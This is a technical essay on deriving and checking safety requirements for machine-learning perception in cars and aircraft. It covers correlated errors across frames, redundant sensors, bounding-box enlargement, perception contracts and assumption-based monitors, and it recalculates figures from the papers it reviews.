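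Patel and Jung studied false detections, but their minimum sample size also applies to misses. The KITTI test data in one of their splits came from 21 drives. By their formula, 21 drives without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 16%, but the case study relies on an upper bound of 6.7% in normal scenes. The case study also assumes that misses within one approach are independent, which Salay and colleagues concede is wrong for unusual-looking cars.

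### Metrics derived from hazards

Salay and colleagues call the miss rates in the case study risk-aware metrics. Each is the share of test frames from a given scenario and viewing condition in which the detector makes an error that belongs to the pattern. For the stopped car, only missing the vehicle directly ahead counts. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement does not affect this metric, though it may count in the metric for another pattern.

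The printed definition mistakenly counts the frames whose output is not in the set of hazardous errors, rather than those whose output is. This would give about 0.95 for normal scenes instead of the published 0.052.

Other researchers build risk into a single score by weighting objects by factors such as speed, distance, size and the damage a collision could do, as in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025). ISCaP instead derives its metrics from the scenario and the rest of the car, so an engineer can trace each metric to a crash it helps to limit. The drawback is that this can take many metrics. With 20 patterns, 5 viewing conditions and 2 types of error, a team would have 200, and any one could have as little data behind it as the crowded scenes did.

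The argument is designed to remain usable after the detector is retrained. Its patterns and viewing conditions depend on the perception task and the rest of the car, so they don't change with the detector. The team runs the new detector on the same test sets, replaces the single-frame error rates and recalculates the bound. Salay and colleagues mention one exception: if the car avoids busy roads because its detector performs poorly there, a better detector may change the exposure. A new detector could also produce longer runs of misses at the same average rate, and the team would then need to recheck the formula that links single frames to sequences.

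Changes elsewhere in the car are more disruptive. If a new tracker dropped objects after 5 consecutive misses instead of 9, then 10 misses would be enough for a dangerous gap. The bound on the crash rate would be about 60 times higher, at one crash every two hours, even with the same detector and test results.

### A shortcut that isn't conservative

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) apply the stopped-car argument to YOLOv5, a camera-based detector. They use about 8,800 images from BDD100K, another public driving dataset. A learning algorithm sorts the training images into ten groups by features such as weather, time of day and contrast. They then exclude two groups, in which the detector is unreliable, from the operational design domain.

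They put the rate of hazardous misses in the remaining groups at 23% of frames. They multiply this by the exposure of 0.0022 from the original case study and a crash rate of 1, which gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour at 10 frames a second.

Salvi and colleagues describe the tracker and the 14 misses, but their calculation leaves this step out and treats a single missed frame as a crash. They call this assumption conservative, and it would be conservative at a low miss rate. But an approach has up to 55 frames. If the detector misses the car in 23% of them, independently each time, the chance of 14 or more misses is about 40%, so including the step would have raised the bound. They also assume the necessity claim without giving evidence for it.

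### Deriving the pattern backwards

Czarnecki and Kuwajima, who both worked on ISCaP, have since given the necessity claim a firmer basis. Their *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) extends the patterns to errors in any component and derives them by working backwards from the crash.

The first step is to calculate, from a model of the car and the road, which braking interruptions can cause a crash. In the example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 54 km/h and normally brakes gently, but can brake much harder if necessary. Interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds never cause a crash. Only interruptions totalling more than 3.57 seconds can cause a crash in the highest of four severity classes. Engineers can therefore set a stricter limit on error sequences that could kill someone than on those that would cause only minor damage.

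Next, they ask which inputs would make the planner interrupt the braking. In their model, the planner stops braking whenever the tracker reports no object, so the dangerous sequences at the planner's input match those at its output. Then they ask which detector errors would make the tracker lose the object. The exact set of these errors is complicated, so they use a larger set that contains it. Their tracker can compensate for misses but never adds any, so 19 lost frames at its output require at least 19 misses at its input. Limiting the total number of misses therefore rules out every dangerous sequence, along with some harmless ones.

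If the models of the planner and tracker are accurate, this establishes necessity much more firmly than an expert review could. But some trackers add lost frames. Many wait for several detections before reporting a new object, so an object that reappears after a gap stays invisible to the planner a little longer. In the highway simulations, treating the reappearing vehicle as new had a similar effect on the controller.

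Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked their results on real driving software in a detailed simulator, again with a stopped car and a tracker that drops objects after 9 misses. Their model predicted that up to 16 misses would be safe. They then deleted the stopped car from consecutive frames at the worst possible moment, with 100 runs for each number of deleted frames.

| Consecutive frames missed | Runs that ended in a collision |
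|---|---|
| 23 | 0% |
| 24 | 17% |
| 27 | 100% |

The model was conservative mainly because the modeled car accelerated as hard as possible during the gap, whereas the real software accelerated more gently. Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that engineers can limit the crash risk by limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames.

Raising the count from 14 misses to 24 would cut the bound for crowded scenes by a factor of more than a million, without any change to the detector. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.110, the upper bound on the miss rate in crowded scenes, the probability of 24 or more misses in 56 frames is about 10⁻⁹. For 14 or more misses in 55 frames, as in the original case study, it was 2 × 10⁻³. The simulations only weakly support such a large change, since 100 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%.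 It is safer to base a requirement on the model's threshold, under which 17 or more misses are potentially dangerous.

The method also requires a car with separate components. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say it doesn't apply to systems made mainly of neural networks, even when developers divide them into modules. The modules exchange internal values that people can't interpret, so engineers have no clear way to say which values are errors or how often errors can be allowed to occur.

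## When errors repeat from frame to frame

The binomial formula used for the runway limit and the stopped-car bound assumes that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. Real misses tend to come in runs, and a run of misses makes these systems fail.

### Why a miss tends to repeat

A trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, and consecutive video images are nearly the same. If a camera takes ten images a second, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots moves 1.5 metres between images, so a sign 60 metres away looks less than 3% larger in the next one. Whatever made the network miss the sign in one image, such as glare, faded paint or a wet lens, is usually still there in the next.

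In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) use what they call an ad hoc rule for how far a car must travel before a new frame counts as new evidence. They assume that errors are probably highly correlated when the car has moved less than a metre, and that little correlation is left after ten metres. By that rule, the 12 runway images, which span about 17 metres, amount to roughly two independent observations of the sign. A network that misses the sign in 10% of independent observations would miss it in both 1% of the time, compared with a target of 0.02%.

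False detections can persist too. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case in which the tracking software AB3DMOT followed a nonexistent object, about 25 metres ahead of a car, for 19 seconds, or 39 frames. If false detections were independent from frame to frame, a run of 39 would occur about twice in a trillion tries, even with a 50% chance of one in every frame. Some of the persistence may come from the tracker, because trackers are designed to keep following objects between detections.

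### The runway requirement with repeated misses

Pai's requirement allows the network to miss the sign in 10% of images. The system fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more of 12 images, and the target for the probability of failure is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. If misses are independent, the probability of failure is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target.

A beta-binomial model shows what happens when misses are correlated. It gives each sign its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution with an average of 0.1, so that some signs are harder than others. With an average miss rate p and a correlation ρ between any two images of the same sign,

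P(exactly i misses) = C(12, i) × B(i + a, 12 − i + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. For p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, a is 0.9 and b is 8.1. The probability of exactly 7 misses is then 0.0051, more than 100 times the figure for independent misses. Adding the probabilities of 8 to 12 misses gives 0.0081.

| Correlation between images | Probability of 7 or more misses in 12 | Roughly one sign in | Multiple of the target |
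|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,500 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 460 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 120 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.073 | 14 | 360 |
| 1 (all 12 alike) | 0.1 | 10 | 500 |

Even a mild correlation of 0.1 makes the system fail about 40 times as often as the target allows. At that correlation, a network that has missed one image of a sign misses any other given image of that sign 19% of the time instead of 10%. In this model, the system meets the target only up to a correlation of about 0.011.

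Meeting the per-image requirement therefore doesn't ensure that the system requirement is met. To meet the target at a correlation of 0.1, the network could miss only about 0.9% of images instead of 12.4%. Alternatively, the system could confirm a sign after 2 detections in 12, but this would cause many more false alerts.

Two networks with the same average miss rate and the same correlation between misses can still produce different system failure rates. If all 12 images share one result for 1% of signs, and misses are independent for the rest, the correlation is again 0.01, but the system fails on about one sign in 950, five times the target rate. The system can also fail more often than it would under full correlation. If a network missed exactly 7 of the 12 images for 17% of signs, and none for the others, its average miss rate would also be 0.1, and the system would fail on all of those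 signs.

### Pai's reply

Pai acknowledges that the images form a correlated time series, so the network's answers are identically distributed but not independent, and the condition for the binomial model "is not met". He keeps the requirements anyway, arguing that they meet the safety objective by construction and that he uses the independence assumption only to specify them, not to verify them. Engineers must test the component against all ten requirements on dependent data, without using the binomial model.

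He also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, a network that always fails. He concludes from this that the requirements are the worst case that can be tolerated, and that any component verified to meet them also meets the objective.

One of the ten requirements applies to the learned component as a whole: the proportion of signs it fails to confirm must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴. A team that tests complete approaches to signs against this limit doesn't need to assume anything about how errors in different frames depend on each other, and it would reject the component with a correlation of 0.1.

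But that limit is the allocated requirement itself, so the reply explains how the aircraft is protected but doesn't show that the restated requirement is equivalent to the allocated one. A developer could deliver a network with the required recall of 0.9 and learn only at the component test that the system misses one sign in 120. The requirements are equivalent "by construction" only if misses are independent. Pai's argument doesn't cover networks whose behaviour lies between random and the worst case, such as one that misses 10% of images in clumps.

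If the limit of 0.187 on the share of misses in a run of 12 applied to every run, it might reject such a network, but it would also reject networks that meet the objective.

To show by direct testing, with 95% confidence, that the component fails on fewer than one sign in 5,000, a team needs about 15,000 separate approaches to signs without a failure. A limit on errors in single images seemed to make that testing unnecessary.

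### Cars that the detector never sees

Salay and colleagues make a similar concession about the stopped-car case. They consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but if a car looks unusual, a detector that misses it once will probably miss it in every later frame. They propose a separate formula for such cars but don't supply one.

If the detector misses one car in 1,000 throughout the approach, these cars alone add roughly 10⁻³ to the probability of a dangerous sequence. The published total probability for all cars is 10⁻⁴, so the bound on crashes becomes about 11 times as high. The change would be hard to see in the test data, because the measured miss rate would rise only from 5.2% to 5.3%.

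Ordinary cars may be a problem too. If the miss rate is at the case study's upper limit of 0.067 and the correlation is 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives about a 5% chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames, compared with the published figure of about one in 87,000.

### From 143 frames to an accuracy of 0.889

Shahbeigi and colleagues account for repeated errors from the start in their lane-keeping example. A car drives along a US highway at a constant 31 metres per second (112 km/h). A learned model finds the lane markings in camera images, and a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of its lane. If the model finds no markings, the tracker extrapolates from earlier ones.

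| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Leave the safe drivable area with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Sideways error above 0.66 m for at most 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolate for at most 0.94 seconds |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889 |
| Model | Recall above 0.910 |
| Model | Precision above 0.995 |

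The perception requirements limit how long an error may last, but the model requirements limit only averages, so whether the two are equivalent depends on how the model requirements are derived. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to later work, but they give enough figures to reconstruct most of this step.

They turn the 0.94 seconds into fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection, which implies 100 frames a second. From this they conclude that the model may report no marking in at most 79.8% of frames. The figure fits a target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, because

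0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Multiplying 94 equal probabilities assumes that the frames are independent, but the car moves only 31 centimetres between frames. Over 94 frames it covers 29 metres, which the ten-metre rule counts as about three independent observations. Multiplying three probabilities instead of 94 gives 0.798³, or about 0.5. The 79.8% also includes frames in which there is no marking to find. If the paint is missing for 29 metres, the tracker runs out of time however good the model is.

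For errors that last 143 frames, Shahbeigi and colleagues don't assume independence. They use what they call a conservative exponential growth model, in which the failure probability starts at p and grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame. The probability of 143 failures in a row must again stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Their limit of 0.027 for p follows if one multiplies the growing probabilities together:

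p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

With p = 0.027, the factors exceed 1 after about 74 frames, and the last one is about 28. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the product isn't a probability. If the factors were capped at 1, the same target would allow an initial failure rate of about 0.24.

The mistake makes the limit stricter, but the model behind it isn't conservative, because it treats failures in successive frames as almost independent. After one failure, it raises the chance of a second from 2.7% to only 2.8%, even though the two images show nearly the same piece of road. Suppose instead that 2.7% of frames fail and that each failure has a 95% chance of continuing into the next frame. The probability that every frame in a given run of 143 fails is then 0.027 × 0.95¹⁴², or about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is some 30,000 times the target. The target is met only if the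 chance of a failure continuing into the next frame is below 88%.

Shahbeigi and colleagues don't explain where the target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ comes from, or whether it applies to an hour of driving or to a single run of frames. An hour contains about 2,500 separate runs of 143 frames. If each had a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 300 times the perception budget.

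### The chosen figures

A failure rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but Shahbeigi and colleagues require only 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They say they balanced the derived figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", and they call 0.889 a practical lower bound that supports the safety target. They don't name the mitigations or calculate their effect.

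Mitigations elsewhere in the car can justify a looser limit, but only if someone quantifies them. Validation results are a worse reason to loosen it, because they only show what the model can already do. If the growth is capped at 1, an accuracy of 0.889 would meet the target, but the paper doesn't make that argument.

The limits on recall and precision are harder to trace. Shahbeigi and colleagues obtain them by exploring combinations of errors where misses and false detections together are at most 0.027 and frames without a detection are at most 0.798. Those constraints alone allow recall as low as 0.88 and precision as low as 0.87, so the published limits of 0.910 for recall and 0.995 for precision must depend on something else.

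A model that meets both these limits always has an accuracy of at least 0.906, so the accuracy requirement of 0.889 is redundant. But if every frame shows a marking, it can be wrong in 9.4% of frames, well above the derived 2.7%.

Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise the limits of such calculations. They write that a blind spot or a gap in the training data can cause a failure that persists with certainty, and that developers have to eliminate it because a probability cannot account for it. Any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, and the team must repeat the safety process. This rule probably improves safety more than the accuracy figure does, because it applies to the errors that the calculation handles badly.

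### Requirements on whole encounters

The most direct remedy is to state the model's requirement for a sequence of frames. For the runway, the requirement would be that the network misses 7 or more of the 12 images in fewer than one approach in 5,000. For the lane markings, it would limit how often the model goes 94 frames without reporting a marking that is there. Developers can measure both rates on recorded sequences without assuming anything about how errors in different frames depend on each other.

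The acceptable length of a run of errors has to be derived from the rest of the system. In the simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, perception gaps of more than 0.4 seconds caused collisions on highways. Stop-and-go traffic had fewer collisions, but the car came within a metre of another vehicle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% when perception worked normally. A limit set only to prevent collisions would allow many of these near misses.

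Requirements can also measure an error by its effect over time. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* calculates the constant deceleration needed to avoid a collision in each frame with an error, then combines the frames into one score. If the system detects an object that doesn't exist, the score reflects the unnecessary braking. If it misses a real object, the score is the hardest braking that the miss makes necessary. Missing a nearby object for many frames therefore counts for much more than missing a distant one for a single frame.

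Testing whole encounters takes more data, because each encounter counts only once, however many frames it contains. A team that wants to keep a per-image limit can choose one that holds under any form of dependence, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues did for their single obstacle. For the runway, the probability of 7 or more misses cannot exceed 12p/7. Meeting the target under any form of dependence would therefore take a miss rate of about 0.00012, roughly 1,000 times stricter than 0.124. Current detectors are unlikely to achieve that, so in practice a team would either test whole encounters or model the dependence.

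### Modelling the dependence

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a paper on testing cars with artificial perception errors, cites several statistical models of sensors, including a 2018 model built on hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model assumes that the sensor is always in one of a few unobserved states, such as "clear" and "dazzled". Each state has its own error rate and tends to last for many frames, so errors cluster as they do on the road. Engineers can fit such a model to recorded drives and use it in place of the binomial formula.

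The fitted model becomes another assumption in the safety case and needs its own evidence. There is least evidence for the long runs of errors that matter most. For example, a model fitted to a month of dry weather would have no "wet lens" state.

Errors in different components can also depend on each other. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulates cars that meet hazards at junctions. In one of its studies, the driving policy, which decides what the car does, is at least as likely to fail when perception has failed as when it has worked. This dependence had little effect on overall safety, because perception failures were rare in the model and an accident of this kind happens only if both components fail on the same hazard. The result would be less reassuring for a detector that fails often, or that fails on the same kind of hazard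 every time.

### A second kind of sensor

A different sensor might see an object that the first one repeatedly misses. Mobileye, which develops driving systems, has built one test vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar (laser scanning) alone. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* explains that each of these two systems has to sense the whole scene, whereas many other cars use sensors that each cover part of it. The company combines the two systems in its production design and expects a much longer mean time between failures.

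The arithmetic is attractive. If each channel misses a dangerous object once in 10,000 encounters, and the misses are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. Gottschalk and colleagues show how quickly correlation removes this advantage. For two channels with the same small failure probability p and a correlation ρ between their failures,

probability that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

With ρ = 0.01, both channels miss the object about once in a million encounters, 100 times as often as independent ones.

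Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly errors were correlated between pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Using different network designs and starting weights barely changed it. Training the networks on separate data reduced it most, but for letters it was still about 0.58. Those networks were about 90% accurate, so both would be wrong on about 6.5% of letters, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent.

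The correlation was highest, close to 1, on the images where the networks were most confident. When one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too, so a monitor that relies on the networks disagreeing would miss these errors. Training the networks to make different mistakes could reduce the correlation to zero, but it also made each network less accurate.

These are small experiments, and Gottschalk and colleagues say the results don't directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar. They did imitate different sensors by showing networks the same three-dimensional digit from up to five directions. This reduced the correlation more effectively, though not to the level independence would require.

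Real sensors differ more than that. Low sun dazzles a camera but doesn't affect radar. Some causes of error still affect both channels. A van can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the car, and heavy fog weakens both cameras and lidar. Both channels may also miss the same person if developers train them on labels that leave out wheelchair users, as the *nuScenes* detection task does. And if the car brakes whenever either channel reports an object, it brakes for the false detections of both.

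Developers also have to show that the correlation between channels is low. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that direct proof of better-than-human perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent channels would reduce this to about 52 million in the best case, but a correlation of 0.01 would raise it to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy doesn't make a car's safety much easier to prove, even when it makes the car safer.

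Labelling by hand is part of that cost, and comparing sensors with each other is much cheaper. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites work by Berk, Straub and colleagues on using redundant sensors to assess reliability, including whether this requires a reference truth (an independent record of what was really there). Two sensors that miss the same object still agree with each other, so any such method needs an assumption about shared errors.

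Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that a high mean time between failures is critical but not sufficient, and that developers must also eliminate unreasonable risks. A car that hit every overturned lorry it met could still have a high mean time between failures, because overturned lorries are rare.

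## Proving that a bound on perception error keeps the system safe

The requirements derived so far mostly limit how often a model may be wrong, and runs of related errors can undermine them. A requirement can instead limit how large each error may be. If engineers prove that the system stays safe as long as every error is within that limit, it doesn't matter whether errors in successive frames are related. They can rarely prove that the model's errors will always stay within the limit, so they still rely on testing for that.

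### How far to enlarge a box

A detector may find a pedestrian but draw the box too small or too far to one side. A planner that treats everything outside the box as free space could then steer into the part of the person that sticks out. One remedy is to enlarge every box by an amount that follows from the intersection over union (IoU) before it reaches the planner.

Suppose the IoU of the predicted box and the true box is always at least a, and both boxes are upright rectangles.

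1. The overlap makes up at least a share a of the area the two boxes cover together. That area is at least as large as the true box, so the true box has at most 1/a times the area of the overlap.
2. The overlap lies inside the true box, so the true box is at least as tall as the overlap. Its width can therefore be at most 1/a times the overlap's width, or its area would be too large.
3. On any one side, the true box extends beyond the overlap by at most (1/a − 1) times the overlap's width. The overlap also lies inside the predicted box, so the true box extends beyond the predicted box by at most (1/a − 1) times the predicted box's width.

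The same argument works for height, so extending the predicted box on each side by (1/a − 1) times its width horizontally and (1/a − 1) times its height vertically always covers the true box.

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, prove the same result in a different form. They keep the centre of the predicted box fixed and multiply its width and height by (2 − *a*)/*a*, which equals 1 + 2(1/*a* − 1), so the two versions agree. They also show that no smaller factor is always enough. If the predicted box has the same height as the true box, shares its left edge and covers exactly a fraction *a* of it, the missing strip on the right is (1/*a* − 1) times as wide as the prediction, which is exactly the width the enlargement adds on that side.

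They compared the proved factor with the largest factor a YOLOv5 detector needed for the widths of cars in its training images, which came from a driving simulator.

| Minimum IoU | Extension on each side | Proved factor | Largest measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 0.7 | 43% | 1.86 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 3.00 | 2.26 |

An enlargement factor set from statistics can be too small. At an IoU of 0.5, the average factor needed was 1.08, but even the average plus six standard deviations, 1.78, would have left part of at least one car in these images uncovered.

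At an IoU of 0.5, the proved factor triples the height of every box, including the accurate ones. If the car judges distance from apparent height, a perfectly detected person 60 metres away would seem to be 20 metres away, and the car might brake for no reason. A planner that already leaves a margin around objects needs less enlargement. For detected cars, which can appear up to 7.4 metres wide when seen at an angle, Schuster and colleagues calculate that a half-metre margin reduces the factor only from 3 to 2.87. At an IoU of 0.9, a margin of about 83 centimetres makes enlargement unnecessary.

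The formula also works in reverse. If the planner can tolerate boxes enlarged by a factor of 1.5, the detector needs an IoU of at least 0.8. This ML-specific requirement is derived from what the rest of the car can handle, whereas the usual threshold of 0.5 is not. It is sufficient for coverage but not equivalent to it, because a centred box twice as wide and twice as tall as the pedestrian covers them completely with an IoU of only 0.25.

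*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) directly defines a safe pedestrian detection as one whose box strictly contains the labelled box. Both versions depend on accurate labels, and neither helps when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge. Schuster and colleagues leave misses to future work.

### Perception contracts

The box result covers only the step from the detector's output to the planner's input. A perception contract covers the whole loop, in which an error changes how the car moves and therefore what its sensors detect next.

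Take an invented car that must stay within 0.9 metres of the centre of its lane. At each step, its controller moves it sideways by half its estimated distance from the centre. If the car is d metres to the right and the model's estimate is e, its next position is d − e/2, which is within the limits exactly when

2(d − 0.9) ≤ e ≤ 2(d + 0.9)

When the car is in the middle of the lane, any estimate between −1.8 and 1.8 metres is acceptable. At the right-hand limit, the acceptable range is 0 to 3.6 metres. There, an estimate 2 metres too far to the right does no harm, but one 1 metre too far to the left lets the car go past the limit. Under a cap on average error, the harmless mistake would count as the worse one.

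The inequality is a perception contract, which gives a set of acceptable estimates for each true state. The model's estimates must always fall within this set (conformance), which engineers check by testing. The system must also stay safe whichever estimate from the set the controller receives (correctness), which engineers prove.

The approach grew out of *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, in which Hsieh, Li and colleagues built approximations of perception models from safety requirements, data and analysis of the downstream code. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) added a general theory and a way to find contracts automatically. A learning algorithm proposes a decision tree that separates acceptable estimates from unacceptable ones. A solver then looks for an estimate that the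 tree accepts but that would break the safety condition. If the solver finds one, the learning algorithm adds it to its examples and proposes a new tree.

Astorga and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lane-keeping vehicle, with about 24,000 images divided into 40 regions by the vehicle's position and heading. The most flexible version of the method found a contract for every region. In 10 of the 40, however, some of the network's estimates were unsafe, for example when the vehicle was near the edge and facing outwards. The contracts for those regions exclude the unsafe estimates, so the network violates those contracts and the vehicle as a whole isn't proved safe. The solver also relies on approximations and sometimes returned only false counterexamples. In those cases Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract, which they concede falls short of a proof.

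### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, apply the idea to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and direction. The aircraft starts its approach 2.3 kilometres out and 120 metres up. To be safe, it must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point.

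The contract is a ball of acceptable estimates whose centre and radius depend on the aircraft's true state. The algorithm fits the ball to 40,000 sampled images, aiming for at least 90% of estimates to fall inside. It then calculates every position the aircraft could reach given any estimate in the ball. If some of those positions lie outside the safe boxes, it removes the lighting conditions in which the network does worst, divides the starting positions into smaller groups and fits a new contract.

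After 12 rounds, all reachable positions were inside the boxes, and 92.4% of the sampled estimates were inside the contract. The algorithm had also mapped part of an operational design domain. It removed most of the very dark and very bright conditions, as expected, but also a patch of nearly normal light in which sun glare hid the runway points.

The theorem requires every estimate to be inside the contract, but only 92.4% were. In 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions, the share was higher, at 98.6%. Each landing involved about 1,000 estimates, so an average of 14 per landing fell outside. The proof doesn't cover a landing with even one estimate outside the contract. All 30 landings were safe anyway, although one left the region calculated in the proof. In the conditions the algorithm had removed, 8 of 10 landings were unsafe.

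The contract is therefore a good guide to when this system works, but the proof doesn't establish that its landings are safe. Guaranteeing that no more than one landing in 1,000 includes an estimate outside the contract, however the errors depend on each other, would require that no more than about one estimate in a million fall outside it. In a second case study, of a racing drone, Li and colleagues aimed for only 70% conformance to the contract.

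In a later version, *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove that an aircraft whose perception meets the contract will get close to its desired path, which is a stronger guarantee than staying inside a region. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the path that must keep falling until the aircraft is close. They found contracts both for simulated images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare with varying light and snow, but they still estimate conformance to the contracts from samples.

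### From a confusion matrix to a probability

A contract treats an estimate as either acceptable or not. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) instead calculate how often the detector's mistakes cause the car to violate its requirement. They start from a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each detector answer for each true class. They write the requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic so that a formula can describe a whole drive.

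A small invented example shows the method. A car is travelling at speed 2 towards a pedestrian and has three time steps in which to stop. At each step it slows by 1 if the detector reports a pedestrian, and otherwise it keeps its speed. The requirement is "always, if a pedestrian is present and three steps have passed, the speed is 0". With a recall of 0.9, the probabilities develop like this:

| | Speed 2 | Speed 1 | Stopped |
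|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| After step 3 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 |

The table describes a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present state and chance. The car meets its requirement with probability 97.2%. An engineer who needs 99.99% can work backwards to find that recall must be about 99.4%. The same chain also shows that if the detector reports a pedestrian at 5% of steps when nobody is there, these false alarms stop the car at 0.7% of empty crossings.

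Real cases have far more states, so Badithela and colleagues construct the chain automatically and pass it to a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probability of a temporal-logic formula. In their example, the detector labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times in 15, as another object twice and as empty pavement three times. A car starting at speed 10 has just enough room to stop if it slows down at every one of ten steps. Either of the first two labels slows it at the first nine steps, but only "pedestrian" makes it stop at the last. The probability that it stops is

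(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

The paper prints 0.895, ten times too much. The car stops for about one pedestrian in 11, not nine in ten.

They prove that the chain gives the right probability under the strong assumption that the confusion matrix describes every step. The chain draws a new, independent error at each step. If the three readings in the small example were always the same, the probability of stopping would fall from 97.2% to 90%. The matrix is also the same at every distance, and whatever is on the pavement never moves.

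*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) removes some of these weaknesses. Its perception model uses detection probabilities that vary with the system's state, such as distance, and includes confidence intervals to allow for limited data. The paper proves that combining this model with conservative models of the controller and the vehicle gives a system model that is also conservative with high probability. Its case studies cover emergency braking, including one with a realistic detector in the CARLA driving simulator.

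### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

Both approaches so far need data from the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead analyzes the rest of the system without the network and derives what the network must do to keep the system safe.

The example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses images of a taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

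The analysis divides position and heading into three bands each and models the controller and the aircraft as a machine with 99 states. With perfect estimates, this machine never reaches an unsafe state. The analysis then lets the estimates take any value and excludes every sequence of estimates that leads to an unsafe state. The remaining sequences, which are all those that keep the aircraft safe, form the weakest assumption.

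Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a perception system meets the assumption if and only if the modelled aircraft stays safe. This is one of the few published results that amount to equivalence. The method also works when position is divided more finely. With 101 position bands, the machine has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and a laptop found the assumption in about 82 seconds.

Developers can also derive simpler requirements for single images. Suppose the aircraft is right of the centre band and pointing further right. Only a left turn is safe, so the network must give one of the three estimates, out of nine possible, that produce a left turn. It may wrongly place the aircraft in the centre band, for example, as long as it reports the heading correctly. Meeting these requirements is enough to keep the system safe, but they are stricter than the assumption they come from.

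The network doesn't meet them reliably. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran it on 11,108 images and published the error rates for each band. If errors in position and heading are independent, as in their model, the network gives an unacceptable estimate about 26% of the time in the state just described.

They therefore propose using the assumption as a monitor while the aircraft is moving. The true position isn't available then, so the monitor uses a version of the assumption that depends only on the estimates, and it stops the system before a sequence becomes unsafe. In the model, this guarantees safety whatever the network does. But the probability of such a stop approaches 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

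The monitor doesn't need the true position because the modelled aircraft always responds to a command in the same way. The monitor's seven states match the seven safe combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. In effect, it computes the aircraft's position from the starting point and the commands since then. A gust of wind or a slippery patch would make that position wrong, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

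### The proof is about a model

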